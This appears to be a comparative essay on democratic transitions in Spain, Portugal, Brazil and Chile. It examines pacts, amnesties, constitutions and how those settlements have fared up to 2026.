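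The drafters ended the state religion but required the authorities to cooperate with "the Catholic Church and other confessions." They guaranteed a right to education and the freedom to found schools. The state would help schools that met legal requirements, but the drafters left later parliaments to set those requirements. The left could therefore expect more public control of Catholic schools, while the right could expect continued subsidies.

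The drafters put two competing ideas about the regions into a single article, which affirms the "indissoluble unity" of the Spanish nation and also grants autonomy to its "nationalities and regions." They did not define a nationality or list which places qualified. Basque and Catalan nationalists thought their nations had their own right to decide how to govern themselves. Most other deputies held that only the Spanish nation had the power to make a constitution, and their view prevailed. The constitution provided routes to autonomy and lists of powers, but did not settle which autonomous regions there would be.

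Seven Basque Nationalist deputies abstained in the final vote on the constitution, and five from Alianza Popular voted against it. In the referendum of December 6, 1978, 87.9% of voters approved the constitution on a turnout of 67.1%. In the Basque Country, more than half the electorate did not vote.

### Did the pacts freeze Spanish democracy?

Encarnación argues that Spain's pacts did not produce the "frozen" democracy that Karl feared. The unions stayed active, social spending grew, and voters punished the parties that had negotiated. The UCD fell from 47.1% of the seats in 1977 to 3.1% in 1982 and soon disappeared. Between 1977 and 1989, an average of 17% of the vote or seats changed hands between parties at each election, about twice the rate in stable democracies.

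He says Spain escaped because the bargaining included almost everyone from Communists to conservatives, and because the left-wing parties had deep roots among the workers who would have to accept the results. In Venezuela and Colombia, by contrast, two parties used their pacts to share power between themselves.

Some of his evidence is weaker than it looks. He counts the Communists among the parties that did badly after the pacts, but they won only 5.7% of the seats in June 1977, before the Moncloa talks began. He also treats the conservative Popular Party, which won power in 1996, as a newcomer with no part in the pacts. But it was the successor to Alianza Popular, whose founder, the former Franco minister Manuel Fraga, had helped draft the constitution. The rise in spending and the collapse of the UCD are better evidence, because they show that the pacts did not prevent large changes in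 policy or government.

Critics of what many Spaniards call the "pact of forgetting" argue instead that the settlement wronged the victims of the dictatorship, since nobody investigated the killings and torture and many families never recovered their relatives' bodies. In 2000 a new association, led by the journalist Emilio Silva, began to exhume mass graves. The historian Santos Juliá replied that Spaniards had never stopped writing about the war and had chosen not to use it against one another, which is not the same as forgetting it. Encarnación has since written that new democracies tend to put peace and stability before justice. That may explain Spain's choice in 1977, when a coup was a real possibility, but it is a weaker reason for keeping to that choice decades later.

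### The terms since 1978

The danger of a coup was real. On February 23, 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and some 200 civil guards seized parliament, while a general put tanks on the streets of Valencia. The king went on television to defend the constitution, and the plotters surrendered the next day. Even the coup ended in a negotiation, with the authorities agreeing not to prosecute some of the participants. Courts convicted the leaders, and the army never tried again. In 1986 parliament let the expelled democratic officers return.

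The amnesty nonetheless continued to protect officials after the army's decline. Fearon and Francois would expect such a guarantee to weaken once the old elite could no longer defend it by force, so Spain counts against that part of their theory. Parliament changed the amnesty law in January 1984, but only to help its beneficiaries. BOE's *Ley 1/1984, de 9 de enero, de adición de un nuevo artículo* (1984), published in the state gazette, provides that their claims to the rights granted by the amnesty never expire.

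A 2007 memory law expanded compensation and declared the sentences of Franco's political courts illegitimate, without annulling them. In 2008 the judge Baltasar Garzón opened an investigation into more than 100,000 disappearances, but a higher court halted it. The Supreme Court acquitted him of abusing his office in 2012, but held that the amnesty and time limits ruled out prosecutions. Victims had meanwhile turned to a court in Argentina, which wanted to question two former officers about torture. Spanish judges refused to extradite them in 2014.

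Lawyers still disagree about what the amnesty covers. *Releyendo la Ley de Amnistía de 1977* (2023) argues that the clauses on officials concerned police abuses of dissidents in the 1960s and 1970s, not crimes from the Civil War or the early dictatorship. A second memory law, in 2022, annulled the political sentences, made the state responsible for finding the missing, and required courts to interpret the amnesty in line with international law. It did not repeal the amnesty, and by the end of 2024 no Spanish court had convicted a Franco-era official of torture or killing.

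Parliament has made few changes to the constitution. In 1992 it allowed citizens of other European countries to stand in local elections, in 2011 it limited public deficits, and in 2024 it replaced outdated language about people with disabilities. None of these amendments changed the bargains of 1978. Amending the articles on the crown, religious freedom or national unity requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers, the election of a new parliament, a second two-thirds vote in both chambers, and a referendum. Spain's party system and social policy have changed since the transition, but this part of the settlement has barely changed. When Juan Carlos abdicated in favor of his son in 2014, there had still been no separate vote on the monarchy.

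The vague wording on the regions has caused the most trouble. After the attempted coup, the UCD and the Socialists agreed on a law to make regional powers more uniform, but the Constitutional Court struck down parts of it. In 2010 the court also cut back a new statute of autonomy that Catalan voters had approved. The Catalan government held an independence referendum in October 2017 in defiance of the court, and the Spanish government removed it from office. The Supreme Court sentenced nine separatist leaders to between 9 and 13 years in prison, and the government pardoned them in 2021.

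In November 2023 the Socialists, who needed separatist votes to stay in power, proposed an amnesty for people involved in the Catalan conflict. The bill, published by Confilegal (2023), cites the 1977 amnesty law as its most important precedent. Parliament passed it in 2024, and the Constitutional Court upheld most of it the following year. Carro had asked for a guarantee that the 1977 amnesty would be the last, but later parliaments were free to pass another.

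## Case history: Portugal's revolution, and its comparison with Spain

The politicians who bargained over Spain's new regime had just watched a revolution in Portugal. Castaño notes in *A pacted transition?* (2024) that some scholars think Portugal's example encouraged them to negotiate. Nobody bargained with Caetano over his exit, but Castaño argues that the officers who overthrew him then signed pacts with the political parties, and that Portuguese democracy depended on those pacts.

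### From a coup to a revolution

The coup's organizers were mostly captains and majors. Their group, the Armed Forces Movement (MFA), began in 1973 as a protest against decrees that let conscripted officers overtake career officers. It turned against the regime over the colonial wars in Africa. On April 25, 1974, its troops took control of Lisbon. Crowds came out to cheer them and put carnations in their rifles, which gave the Carnation Revolution its name. The MFA promised elections within a year for an assembly that would write a constitution.

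The victors soon split. In *The democratisation of Portugal and its legacies*, Costa Pinto traces the main conflict to decolonization, which set a few conservative generals against the MFA. One of those generals, António de Spínola, became the first president. The first provisional prime minister left in July 1974, and Vasco Gonçalves, a left-wing officer close to the Communists, succeeded him. Spínola resigned in September.

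Meanwhile, residents organized to demand better housing, squatters moved into empty homes, and workers occupied factories. Fernandes (2012), in *Civil Society after Dictatorship*, reports that about 1.5 million people belonged to unions in 1975, half the economically active population. In the south, landless laborers began occupying large estates early that year. A year later, collective farms with elected boards and fixed wages covered 23% of Portugal's farmland. The movement was uneven even there, with unions signing up 62% of the workforce in the district of Beja but less than 20% in Portalegre.

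On March 11, 1975, Spínola took part in a failed coup, which strengthened the officers he wanted to remove. They met that night and created a Council of the Revolution to direct the country. Most of those present wanted to cancel the coming election or postpone it indefinitely, and only strong opposition from the new president, General Francisco da Costa Gomes, stopped them. Within days the government nationalized the banks and insurance companies. It later took over steelworks and much of public transport, and at the end of March it introduced unemployment benefits.

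### The election of April 1975

The parties now feared that the officers would call off the vote. They had been negotiating with the MFA since February, and on April 11 they signed a pact that included almost none of their proposals. It committed the future assembly to a constitution in which soldiers would supervise elected politicians. In return, the election went ahead two weeks later, on the first anniversary of the coup, with a turnout of 91.7%.

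| Party | Position | Vote | Seats (of 250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialists (PS) | Center-left | 37.9% | 116 |
| Popular Democrats (PPD, later PSD) | Center-right | 26.4% | 81 |
| Communists (PCP) | Left | 12.5% | 30 |
| Democratic and Social Center (CDS) | Conservative | 7.6% | 16 |
| Portuguese Democratic Movement (MDP) | Allied with the Communists | 4.1% | 5 |
| Popular Democratic Union (UDP) | Far left | 0.8% | 1 |

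The Socialists, the Popular Democrats and the CDS all wanted a parliamentary democracy, and together they won 72% of the vote. Radical officers had urged people to cast blank ballots. Only 7% of ballots were blank or invalid, so the officers had little support even if all of those ballots were votes for them.

The result did not immediately change who governed. In June the MFA declared that the new assembly should have no official say in national politics, and in July it approved a plan that ignored the elected assembly and called for a pyramid of local and regional "popular assemblies". The Socialists and Popular Democrats left the government and held huge rallies against Gonçalves. Nine members of the Council of the Revolution also rebelled, complaining that a "revolutionary vanguard" was forcing its project on the country. Gonçalves lost his post in September. In Portugal, then, moderate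 parties also used mass mobilization, in their case to defend the election result.

By November the revolutionaries dominated Lisbon and the south, and their opponents held the center and north. On November 25, left-wing paratroopers revolted and occupied air bases, and troops under Eanes defeated them. The Portuguese still argue about who planned the revolt and whether it was an attempted coup. The Communist Party held back, which kept it in the government and saved it from a ban that some of the victors wanted.

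### A pact inside a rupture

The winning officers wanted to keep the essence of the April pact, but the leaders of the two largest parties threatened to leave the government unless the Council revised it. The Council's first offer would have let it veto the choice of prime minister. Francisco Sá Carneiro, leader of the Popular Democrats, called the plan a military dictatorship "with a liberalizing façade." The Council gave up that veto and reduced the range of laws it could block, and the two sides signed a new pact on February 26, 1976.

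| | Pact of April 1975 | Pact of February 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of president | By parliament and an assembly of MFA officers | By the voters |
| Assembly of MFA officers | Kept | Abolished |
| Council of the Revolution | The most important political body, with power over the president and government | Adviser to the president, judge of whether laws are constitutional, and sole lawmaker on the armed forces |

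The parties got much more in February than they had ten months earlier. By then they had won an election, and the most radical officers had lost a military confrontation. Both probably helped, and the order of events makes it hard to say which mattered more.

Castaño describes the constitution of April 2, 1976, as a formal version of the February pact rather than the assembly's own free work. That description fits the constitution's rules on the president and the Council, but it fits the rest less well because the assembly had almost finished its work before the new talks began. Every party voted for the text except the CDS, which found it too ideological.

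Unlike in Spain, the guarantees in these pacts went to the soldiers who had destroyed the dictatorship, while its former leaders got nothing.

### Which terms of 1976 lasted

The military's powers lasted six years. In June 1976 Eanes won the presidency with 61.6% of the vote, backed by the Socialists, the Popular Democrats and the CDS. He also chaired the Council and led the general staff. He made Council members who commanded troops give up one of the two posts, and he restored the ordinary chain of command. The Council kept its constitutional powers but could no longer count on soldiers to back it.

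The February pact had also allowed the second parliament to amend the constitution, and so to remove the Council. A right-wing alliance won a majority in 1980 and wanted to use a referendum to avoid the two-thirds majority required for amendments. Eanes had agreed with the Socialists to rule this out, and he won re-election that December. The alliance had only 134 of the 250 seats, so it needed the Socialists' votes. The Socialists agreed to abolish the Council and weaken the presidency but insisted on keeping the constitution's economic model. The revision passed in August 1982 with 195 votes.

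Fearon and Francois predict that guarantees for soldiers fade as the soldiers lose power, and this sequence fits that prediction better than Spain's amnesty does. The officers did not resist, perhaps because the decline was gradual and followed rules they had signed.

The economic terms took longer to change. The 1976 constitution called the nationalizations irreversible and committed the country to a transition to socialism and a classless society. In 1989 the Socialists and the center-right removed the ban on selling nationalized companies, along with most of the revolutionary language. The preamble, which has no practical force, still mentions opening the way to a socialist society.

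Social rights have lasted better. The constitution still guarantees rights to health care, housing, education and social security, although parliament weakened the right to health care in 1989. The national health service, which the constitution had promised would be free, now only has to tend towards being free, taking people's means into account. Proportional representation and the direct election of the president also survive.

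Parliament last amended the constitution in 2005. Chega, a right-wing populist party founded in 2019, proposed another revision in May 2026, but the speaker referred the proposal for further examination because he doubted that it complied with the constitution (Observador, *Chega faz aditamento ao seu projeto de revisão constitucional*, 2026). Chega has since added limits on increases in the retirement age. The party says it has agreed with the governing PSD to start the revision process in January 2027 (Jornal Económico, *Chega faz aditamento ao seu projeto de revisão constitucional*, 2026). Its leader, André Ventura, wants parliament to approve the revision on November 25, 2027, the anniversary of the radicals' defeat (Lourinho, *André Ventura desafia PSD e quer aprovar revisão constitucional*, 2026).

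The Socialists agreed to let the 2027 budget pass on condition that the constitution's "material limits," a list of principles that no revision may remove, stay in place, and the PSD promised to respect them, according to Executive Digest's *PSD promete manter limites materiais da Constituição* (2026). The PSD has also named the Socialists as its preferred partner. But Carrapatoso (2026), in *O caminho (imprevisível) para a revisão constitucional*, points out that the PSD could pass some changes against the Socialists' wishes. A revision needs 154 of the 230 votes. In the May 2025 election, the PSD's alliance won 91 seats, Chega 60, the Socialists 58 and the Liberal Initiative 9. The PSD's alliance and Chega are 3 votes short, which the Liberals could supply. For the first time, the right could amend the constitution without the Socialists, who have been part of every bargain over it since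 1976.

### Did the radicals endanger democracy?

In her 1997 article "Myths of Moderation," Nancy Bermeo argued that popular organizations need not moderate their demands and behavior for a transition to succeed, as Schwedler explains in *Can Islamists Become Moderates?* (2011). Bermeo was criticizing the assumption, found in many accounts of transitions, that radical movements put democracy at risk because frightened elites will turn to the army. In her account, elites who expect radicals to lose to parties they can live with have reason to put up with strikes and occupations until the vote. If they expect the radicals to win, even a fairly calm movement may alarm them.

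Portugal is a hard test of the usual assumption, since democracy survived there even though workers and soldiers attacked property on a scale that Spanish elites never faced. The moderate party leaders behaved as Bermeo's argument implies. They signed the humiliating April pact because they wanted an election, and they won most of the seats in it. Landowners who had lost their estates formed a confederation and worked with right-wing parties, which won a parliamentary majority in 1979.

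Confidence less clearly explains why property owners did not overthrow the new regime in 1975. They may have lacked the means, because the army they might have turned to had broken into factions. It is harder to explain why the radical officers allowed the election, since they had the power to stop it and the most to lose from it. In *Interests, Inequality, and Illusion in the Choice for Fair Elections* (2010), Bermeo compares this vote with the unfair one of 1911 and finds that illusions and misperceptions strongly influenced choices about whether to hold fair elections. The officers' campaign for blank ballots suggests that they overestimated their support. If so, their mistaken forecast, along with more accurate ones, contributed to Portuguese democracy.

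Moderation also mattered. The Communists' retreat in November helped prevent a longer fight and made it easier to include them in the new regime. Portugal is strong evidence that a transition can survive radical mobilization, but weaker evidence that electoral expectations explain why.

### Why compare Portugal with Spain?

The sociologist Robert Fishman has spent years comparing Portugal and Spain to find out whether a country's route to democracy affects the kind of democracy that follows. The two neighbors both had long right-wing dictatorships that forced workers into official unions and left independent organizations weak. Both became democracies in the same decade and joined the European Community in 1986. Because both democracies survived, the comparison is about their quality and cannot show which route makes democracy more durable.

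Fishman argues that Portugal's revolution overturned social hierarchies and left Portuguese politicians more willing than Spanish ones to listen to protesters and poor people. In *Anomalías del Poder Político en España y Algunas Propuestas para su Estudio*, he describes power in Spain as often hierarchical and not inclusive, even though the system is democratic. He looks at how officials respond to groups such as squatters and how the media cover protest, both of which are hard to quantify.

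*How Democratic Practice Matters*, a chapter of his 2019 book, also concludes that Portugal has done better than Spain at creating jobs, limiting poverty and improving educational results. This adds to the debate over whether pacts "froze" Spanish democracy. Encarnación showed that social spending in Spain rose after the pacts, but Spain may still have done less for poorer citizens than a country with a more radical transition.

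Fernandes applies the same idea to civic organizations and supplies more numbers.

| Measure | Portugal | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Union members as a share of the workforce, 1989 | 28.6% | 9.3% |
| Party members as a share of adults, mid-1970s to early 1990s | 3.5–6.0% | 1.7–2.0% |
| Adults in any association, average of surveys from 1990 to 2002 | 25.7% | 30.5% |
| Adults in any association, separate study of 1999–2002 | 43% | 42% |

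He attributes this to how Portuguese parties competed for support during the revolution, by building ties with unions, farmers and other groups. The Socialists and the center-right, for example, helped create a union confederation to rival the Communist one. Spain's parties did much of their bargaining without such groups, and Spanish associations remained more local and less political. Portugal's unions and parties were stronger even though the country was poorer than Spain and had a weaker democratic tradition.

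Spaniards were at least as likely as the Portuguese to join associations of some kind, and more of them belonged to neighborhood groups, so the figures support a narrower claim than "Portugal has a stronger civil society." Fernandes finds that the effects of the transition lasted only until the late 1990s.

Fernandes's case also challenges Karl's expectation that revolutions lead to single-party rule. Karl and Schmitter avoid the problem by classing Portugal as an imposition, because officers began the change. Fernandes calls it a revolution because of what workers and peasants did next. Both descriptions are accurate, so whether Portugal counts against the theory depends on whether one classifies the transition by how it began or by what followed.

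### Other explanations for the differences

Portugal's army split in 1974, while Spain's remained intact. *Iberian transitions in the 1970s*, an article in Revista IDEES, treats the difference between a state and a regime as essential to understanding both cases. In Portugal, the government could no longer rely on soldiers to clear an occupied farm or factory. In Spain, the regime changed while the police and army kept functioning. The breakdown of the Portuguese state could therefore have produced both the mobilization and the new links between parties and popular groups. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of mobilization from the effect of the breakdown.

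Colonial war was also part of the events in Portugal, where it divided the army. Spain had no equivalent in the 1970s, but it had its own complications, including Basque and Catalan nationalism and the memory of a civil war, which could have made its leaders more cautious about protest whatever kind of transition they chose.

Some of the differences may also have arisen later. In 1977, 27.4% of Spanish workers belonged to unions, close to Portugal's level in 1989. Spanish membership then collapsed during years of high unemployment and, later, conflict between unions and a Socialist government. Fernandes links that conflict to the weak ties left by the transition, but the economic crisis could have driven many members away whatever settlement the transition had produced.

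It is also uncertain whether the transition came first and civic life followed. In *How Civil Society Matters in Democratization* (2013), Fishman argues that each shaped the other through repeated interactions. Portuguese unions, for instance, created a national network in 1970 and mobilized more than 100,000 workers in 1973, before the revolution. And the two cases are not independent if Portugal's revolution made Spanish leaders more eager to negotiate.

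## Case history: Brazil's military-controlled opening

Brazil's generals began loosening their rule in 1974 but kept the presidency until 1985, and Brazilians could not vote for a president until 1989. Brazilians call this slow process the *abertura*, or opening. Spain, by contrast, held a free election nineteen months after Franco died. The officers who took power in Brazil in 1964 had kept Congress and regular elections, which made the regime look lawful. They allowed only two parties, the pro-government Arena and a licensed opposition, the Brazilian Democratic Movement (MDB).

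### Changing the rules to avoid losing

General Ernesto Geisel, who became president in 1974, expected to win freer elections. The economy had grown fast for seven years, and the opposition MDB had been so dispirited in 1972 that it considered disbanding, according to the political scientist Frances Hagopian in *Brazil's Transition* (2015). That November the MDB won 16 of the 22 Senate seats at stake, and its share of the lower house rose from 28% to 44%. Fernando Henrique Cardoso, a sociologist who helped write the party's program and later became president, thought people had voted against falling living standards more than against the regime.

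The government responded in 1976 with the Falcão Law, which reduced candidates' broadcasts to little more than a photograph and a short biography. *O papel das eleições nas transformações do regime militar (1974-1978)* (Gordilho, 2024) describes how it went much further the next year. In March 1977 the MDB blocked a constitutional amendment on the courts, partly because it did not fully restore habeas corpus, the right to challenge a detention before a judge. Geisel accused the party of a "dictatorship of the minority." On April 1 he closed Congress under Institutional Act No. 5, a 1968 decree that gave the president emergency powers, and legislated alone for two weeks. Some analysts suspect that the government wanted its talks with the MDB to fail so that it would have an excuse to close Congress.

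Brazilians call the result the April Package.

| Rule | Before | After April 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional amendments | Two-thirds of each chamber | Absolute majority |
| State governors | Direct elections due in 1978 | Chosen by state electoral colleges |
| Senate seats in 1978 | Voters fill two per state | Voters fill one, the state electoral college fills the other |
| Limits on campaign broadcasts | Municipal elections | All elections |
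| Choice of president | January, after the congressional election | October, before it |
| Next president's term | Five years | Six years |

The Senate rule shows how the package worked. The Senate had 66 seats, three for each of 22 states, and two per state were due to be filled in 1978. If voters had filled both and the MDB had repeated its 1974 success, it would have won 32 more seats and held 48. If voters filled only one seat per state and Arena took all the indirectly elected ones, the same success would leave the MDB with 32 seats and Arena with a majority of 34. Brazilians nicknamed the indirectly elected senators "bionic."

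In 1979 the government abolished the two-party system to split the opposition, and it later banned electoral alliances. In 1982, when it expected to lose its majority in the lower house, it restored the two-thirds rule for constitutional amendments. Opposition parties nevertheless won ten governorships that November, in states with three-fifths of the electorate.

Cardoso compared the regime to a fortress that the opposition had to surround until the people inside came out to bargain. Elections were one source of pressure on the regime. The Catholic Church, lawyers and business leaders also turned against it, and from 1978 the metalworkers' leader Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva led large strikes near São Paulo.

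### The amnesty of 1979

The campaign for an amnesty began in 1975 with the Women's Movement for Amnesty, which collected 16,000 signatures, according to the left-wing newspaper Brasil de Fato. By 1978 a network of committees was demanding a "broad, general and unrestricted" amnesty for prisoners and exiles. General João Figueiredo, who succeeded Geisel in March 1979, sent Congress an amnesty bill in June.

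The government had its own reasons for an amnesty. Carlos Fico's *A negociação parlamentar da anistia de 1979* quotes the government's leader in the Senate, who admitted that he wanted the exiled politicians back so that they would compete with one another. The officers who had run the repression also feared prosecution. The law (Câmara dos Deputados, *Lei nº 6.683, de 28 de agosto de 1979*) forgives political crimes committed between September 1961 and August 1979, along with "connected" crimes, which it defines as crimes "of any nature related to political crimes or committed for political reasons."

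Although the definition did not mention torture or the armed forces, a policeman who had tortured a dissident could say that his crime was related to the dissident's, or that he had acted for political reasons. The law excluded people convicted of terrorism, robbery, kidnapping or personal attacks, so some of the regime's armed opponents stayed in prison.

Fico counted 65 proposals from the opposition MDB to change the bill's first article. Of these, 45 would have kept the protection for the regime's agents, only 11 would have removed it, and 9 were unclear. Most of the party then backed an amendment by Djalma Marinho, an Arena deputy, that would have freed the excluded prisoners while protecting the agents. It failed in the lower house by 206 votes to 202. The Senate would almost certainly have rejected it anyway, because of the bionic senators.

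Fico concludes that most of the opposition knowingly accepted the exchange. One MDB leader said after the committee stage that nobody had threatened Congress. But the bargaining was very unequal, because the generals had chosen a third of the Senate and could have withdrawn the bill. The MDB's votes are evidence that it preferred this amnesty to none, but much weaker evidence that it thought torturers deserved amnesty.

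### Diretas Já

By 1984 the generals were ready to hand the presidency to a civilian, provided an electoral college chose him. The college consisted of members of Congress and delegates from the state legislatures, and the government expected to control it. The opposition wanted voters to choose the president. Its campaign, *Diretas Já* ("Direct Elections Now"), supported a constitutional amendment proposed by a deputy, Dante de Oliveira.

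When André Franco Montoro, the opposition governor of São Paulo, proposed a large rally, his party's executive committee thought the idea insane. At the rally on January 25, 1984, the crowd outside São Paulo's cathedral was too large for the loudspeakers, and some estimates reached 300,000. Contemporary estimates put the April crowds at about a million in Rio de Janeiro and more than a million in São Paulo. Such figures are often too high, but these were among the largest demonstrations in Brazil's history.

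The lower house voted on April 25, with Brasília under emergency measures. The amendment won 298 votes to 65, but 113 deputies stayed away, and it fell 22 votes short of the 320 it needed. Under the rule that Geisel had imposed in 1977, 240 votes would have been enough there, although the Senate would still have had to agree.

The opposition now had to decide whether to compete in the electoral college it had just been denouncing. Ulysses Guimarães, the party's leader, wanted to continue the street campaign. Cardoso and others thought they could win if politicians from the government's side defected. They chose Tancredo Neves, the moderate governor of Minas Gerais, because Guimarães had quarreled too often with the military. General Leônidas Pires Gonçalves later said that most officers believed Neves would not retaliate against them.

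Politicians defected from the government's party after it nominated Paulo Maluf, a divisive former governor of São Paulo. They formed the Liberal Front and supplied Neves's running mate, José Sarney, who had recently chaired the government's party. More than 100 of the 500 delegates at the opposition's convention voted against this ticket. Neves won the electoral college vote in January 1985 by 480 to 180.

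The demonstrators did not win their demand, but they affected the bargain. Government politicians had seen millions of voters reject the regime's way of choosing a president, and many would soon need those voters' support. Hagopian gives more weight to Maluf's nomination, which might have split the party even without the rallies. The rallies probably made defection more attractive, and Maluf's nomination gave the defectors a reason to leave when they did. Elites still set the terms of the bargain, which included the vice presidency.

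That concession unexpectedly made Sarney president, because Neves went into the hospital on the eve of his inauguration and died on April 21. In May, Congress unanimously restored direct presidential elections, gave illiterate citizens the vote and legalized the Communist Party, as the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil Approves Direct Elections* reported. Congress had thus granted the demonstrators' demand a little over a year after their defeat, although Sarney stayed in office until 1990.

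### The constitution of 1988

Sarney called an assembly to replace the military's constitution. The Congress elected in 1986 also served as this assembly, joined by senators who had won their seats in 1982. But the rules let citizens propose text through "popular amendments," each of which needed 30,000 voters' signatures and the sponsorship of three organizations. Unions, churches, business groups and others submitted 122 amendments with more than 12 million signatures. Each voter could sign as many as three amendments, so the number of signers was smaller.

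Public pressure was most visible in the constitution's social chapters, which established a universal right to health care and expanded the rights of workers and indigenous peoples. Citizens could also put subjects before the assembly by petition. One of the largest petitions supported land reform, but conservatives outvoted the reformers and protected productive estates from expropriation for redistribution.

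The armed forces had more direct access to the drafting. They appointed advisers to follow it, and Cardoso discussed the system of government with the army minister. Sarney, who was close to the generals, resisted a parliamentary system and secured a five-year term for himself when most of the opposition wanted four years.

The main argument over the military was whether it should only defend the country or also keep order inside it. Article 142 gave it both tasks, making it responsible for defending the country, guaranteeing the constitutional powers and, when one of those powers asked, guaranteeing law and order. Cardoso considered this a reasonable compromise because soldiers could act internally only at the request of civilian authorities. The article did not specify what would happen if those authorities disagreed.

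Brazilians have amended their constitution more than 130 times, whereas Spaniards have amended theirs only three times. In 1993, Brazilians also voted to keep a presidential republic rather than adopt a monarchy or a parliamentary system. The military role set out in Article 142 has survived, but civilians have reduced the officers' power in other ways. As president, Cardoso replaced the separate army, navy and air force ministries with a Ministry of Defense headed by a civilian.

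### Did the bargain preserve the old elite?

Hagopian's earlier study of Minas Gerais, *The Traditional Political Elite and the Transition to Democracy in Brazil*, argued that the negotiations let old political families recover state offices and control of the parties, which they used to trade jobs and public works for votes. The opposition needed defectors to win the electoral college, so it had to share power with them, and they could then use public resources to resist reform. One example is Antônio Carlos Magalhães, a leading politician under the military who became Sarney's communications minister. His ministry controlled broadcasting licenses, and he played a key part in securing Sarney's extra year.

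One reply, based on Cardoso's account, is that Sarney was too weak in Congress to stop the old opposition from writing broad social rights into the constitution, and that Neves, who was more conservative, might have been better able to restrain it. A second reply is that these families might have survived without a pact. Fernando Collor, who won the direct election of 1989, came from a powerful political family in the poor northeastern state of Alagoas. A politician with money, a television station and a loyal local following could do well under many kinds of transition.

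By 2015 Hagopian had become more optimistic and thought the compromises "did not permanently constrain democracy." She pointed to larger social programs, fairer growth and civilian control of the military. Lula, a former strike leader, won the 2002 election, took office peacefully and governed for eight years, which supports her view. Her revision is convincing about social policy, but events after 2015 made her confidence in civilian control of the military look premature.

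### The amnesty in court

In 2008 the Brazilian Bar Association asked the Supreme Court to rule that the "connected" crimes covered by the 1979 amnesty did not include torture and killing by state agents. In 1979 the association's vice president had accepted that the amnesty bill covered torturers and argued that it should therefore free the regime's armed opponents too. The court refused in April 2010 by seven votes to two. The majority treated the amnesty as part of a political agreement that judges should not rewrite. It also noted that the 1985 amendment calling the constituent assembly had repeated the amnesty, which tied it to the new constitutional order. Cármen Lúcia, who voted with the majority, stressed that the case did not limit the state's duty to investigate and publish what had happened.

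Seven months later the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, whose jurisdiction Brazil had accepted in 1998, reached the opposite conclusion. The case concerned guerrillas whom the army had forcibly disappeared in the Araguaia region in the 1970s. The court held that an amnesty could not prevent Brazil from investigating and punishing such crimes. In 2018 it ruled against Brazil again, over the 1975 killing of the journalist Vladimir Herzog in army custody.

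Brazil complied much more readily in investigating the abuses than in punishing them. A national truth commission reported in 2014 that the state was responsible for 434 deaths and disappearances, and it named 377 people who shared responsibility. Prosecutors brought dozens of criminal cases, but judges dismissed most of them because of the 2010 ruling.

Prosecutors may be able to get around that ruling in cases of disappearance. They argue that hiding a body is a crime that continues until someone finds the body, so it did not end when the period covered by the amnesty closed in August 1979. Justice Flávio Dino supported this reasoning in December 2024, and in February 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to settle the question for all such cases.

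As in Spain, the amnesty kept protecting officials long after the army had left power, which is hard to reconcile with Fearon and Francois's prediction that such guarantees fade. Judges have done more than any military threat to keep Brazil's amnesty in force.

### The coup plot and a new amnesty

Jair Bolsonaro, a former army captain who praised the dictatorship, became president in 2019 and lost the 2022 election to Lula. Some of his supporters claimed that Article 142 made the armed forces a "moderating power" that could settle disputes between the branches of government. On January 8, 2023, a week after Lula took office, a crowd demanding military intervention stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading of Article 142.

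In September 2025 a panel of the court convicted Bolsonaro of leading a plot to stay in power and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison. It also convicted three army generals and a former navy commander. The commanders of the army and air force had testified that they refused to take part. Their refusal suggests that some senior officers, but not all, had accepted civilian control. In June 2026 the court convicted Bolsonaro's son Eduardo of trying to interfere in the case, according to Justiça em Foco's *Supremo condena Eduardo Bolsonaro por tentar interferir no processo* (2026).

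Bolsonaro's allies wanted an amnesty. Congress instead passed a law shortening the sentences, and it took effect in May 2026 despite Lula's veto (Libertad Digital, *El Supremo de Brasil abre la puerta a una rebaja*, 2026). By December 7, a majority of the Supreme Court had voted to uphold it (Diario de Pernambuco, *STF valida dosimetria*, 2026). The leader of Bolsonaro's party had already said shorter sentences were no longer enough and called for an amnesty (Prado, *STF começa hoje a julgar dosimetria e definir alcance da redução*, 2026).

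Supporters of an amnesty for the people convicted over January 8 can cite the 1979 law as a precedent. The opinion article *A anistia de 1979* (2025) argues that the earlier law helped close an authoritarian period, while those convicted had attacked a working democracy. The generals also had more leverage than the plotters, who had already failed. In 1979 the generals still held power and could demand protection in return for continuing the opening.

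Alexandre de Moraes, the justice who led the majority on the sentencing law, would rule out even a partial pardon by Congress or the president for the coup attempt, according to InfoMoney's *Moraes diz que eventuais decretos de anistia sobre 8 de Janeiro* (2026). Justice Kassio Nunes Marques, whom Bolsonaro appointed, disagreed with him about an amnesty, as Correio do Povo's *Moraes e Nunes Marques divergem sobre anistia a condenados* reports. If Moraes's position prevails, the court will deny a new amnesty to people who attacked democracy while its 2010 ruling still protects most of those who tortured for the dictatorship.

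## Case history: Chile's inherited constitution

Chile still uses the constitution that General Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship wrote in 1980, although it has removed most of the powers the text reserved for the military. Brazil replaced its military government's constitution three years after the generals left power. After Pinochet seized power in a coup in September 1973, a commission of lawyers worked on the Chilean text in private for five years. The junta put it to a vote in September 1980, when parties were banned, the press was censored and there was no register of voters. According to the official count, 67% approved it.

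The officers had the country under control and did not obviously need a constitution. *The Constitution-Building Process in Chile* (Montes and Vial, 2005) suggests that they wanted to shut out Marxism and protect private property permanently. They also wanted a legal basis for their rule that courts, investors and foreign governments might accept. The constitution's transitional articles kept Pinochet in office for most of the 1980s but required the junta to name a candidate in 1988 for the next eight years and let voters accept or reject him.

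### Why the opposition entered the 1988 plebiscite

An economic crisis in 1982 pushed unemployment to around 30%, but the regime outlasted the mass protests that followed from 1983 to 1986. By 1986 it was fairly clear that neither demonstrations nor guerrilla attacks would bring it down, so most opposition parties decided to oppose Pinochet under his own rules. This was risky because a defeat would have given him eight more years and a better claim to legitimacy. The Communists held out for popular rebellion until the last moment. The Christian Democrats, Socialists and others formed a coalition, the Concertación, and began registering voters.

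The opposition's chances improved when the Constitutional Tribunal, whose members the regime had appointed, ruled that an independent electoral court must oversee the plebiscite. The junta had planned to have that court ready only for the later congressional elections. The opposition organized its own count to guard against fraud. On October 5, 1988, 55% voted against Pinochet and 43% voted for him.

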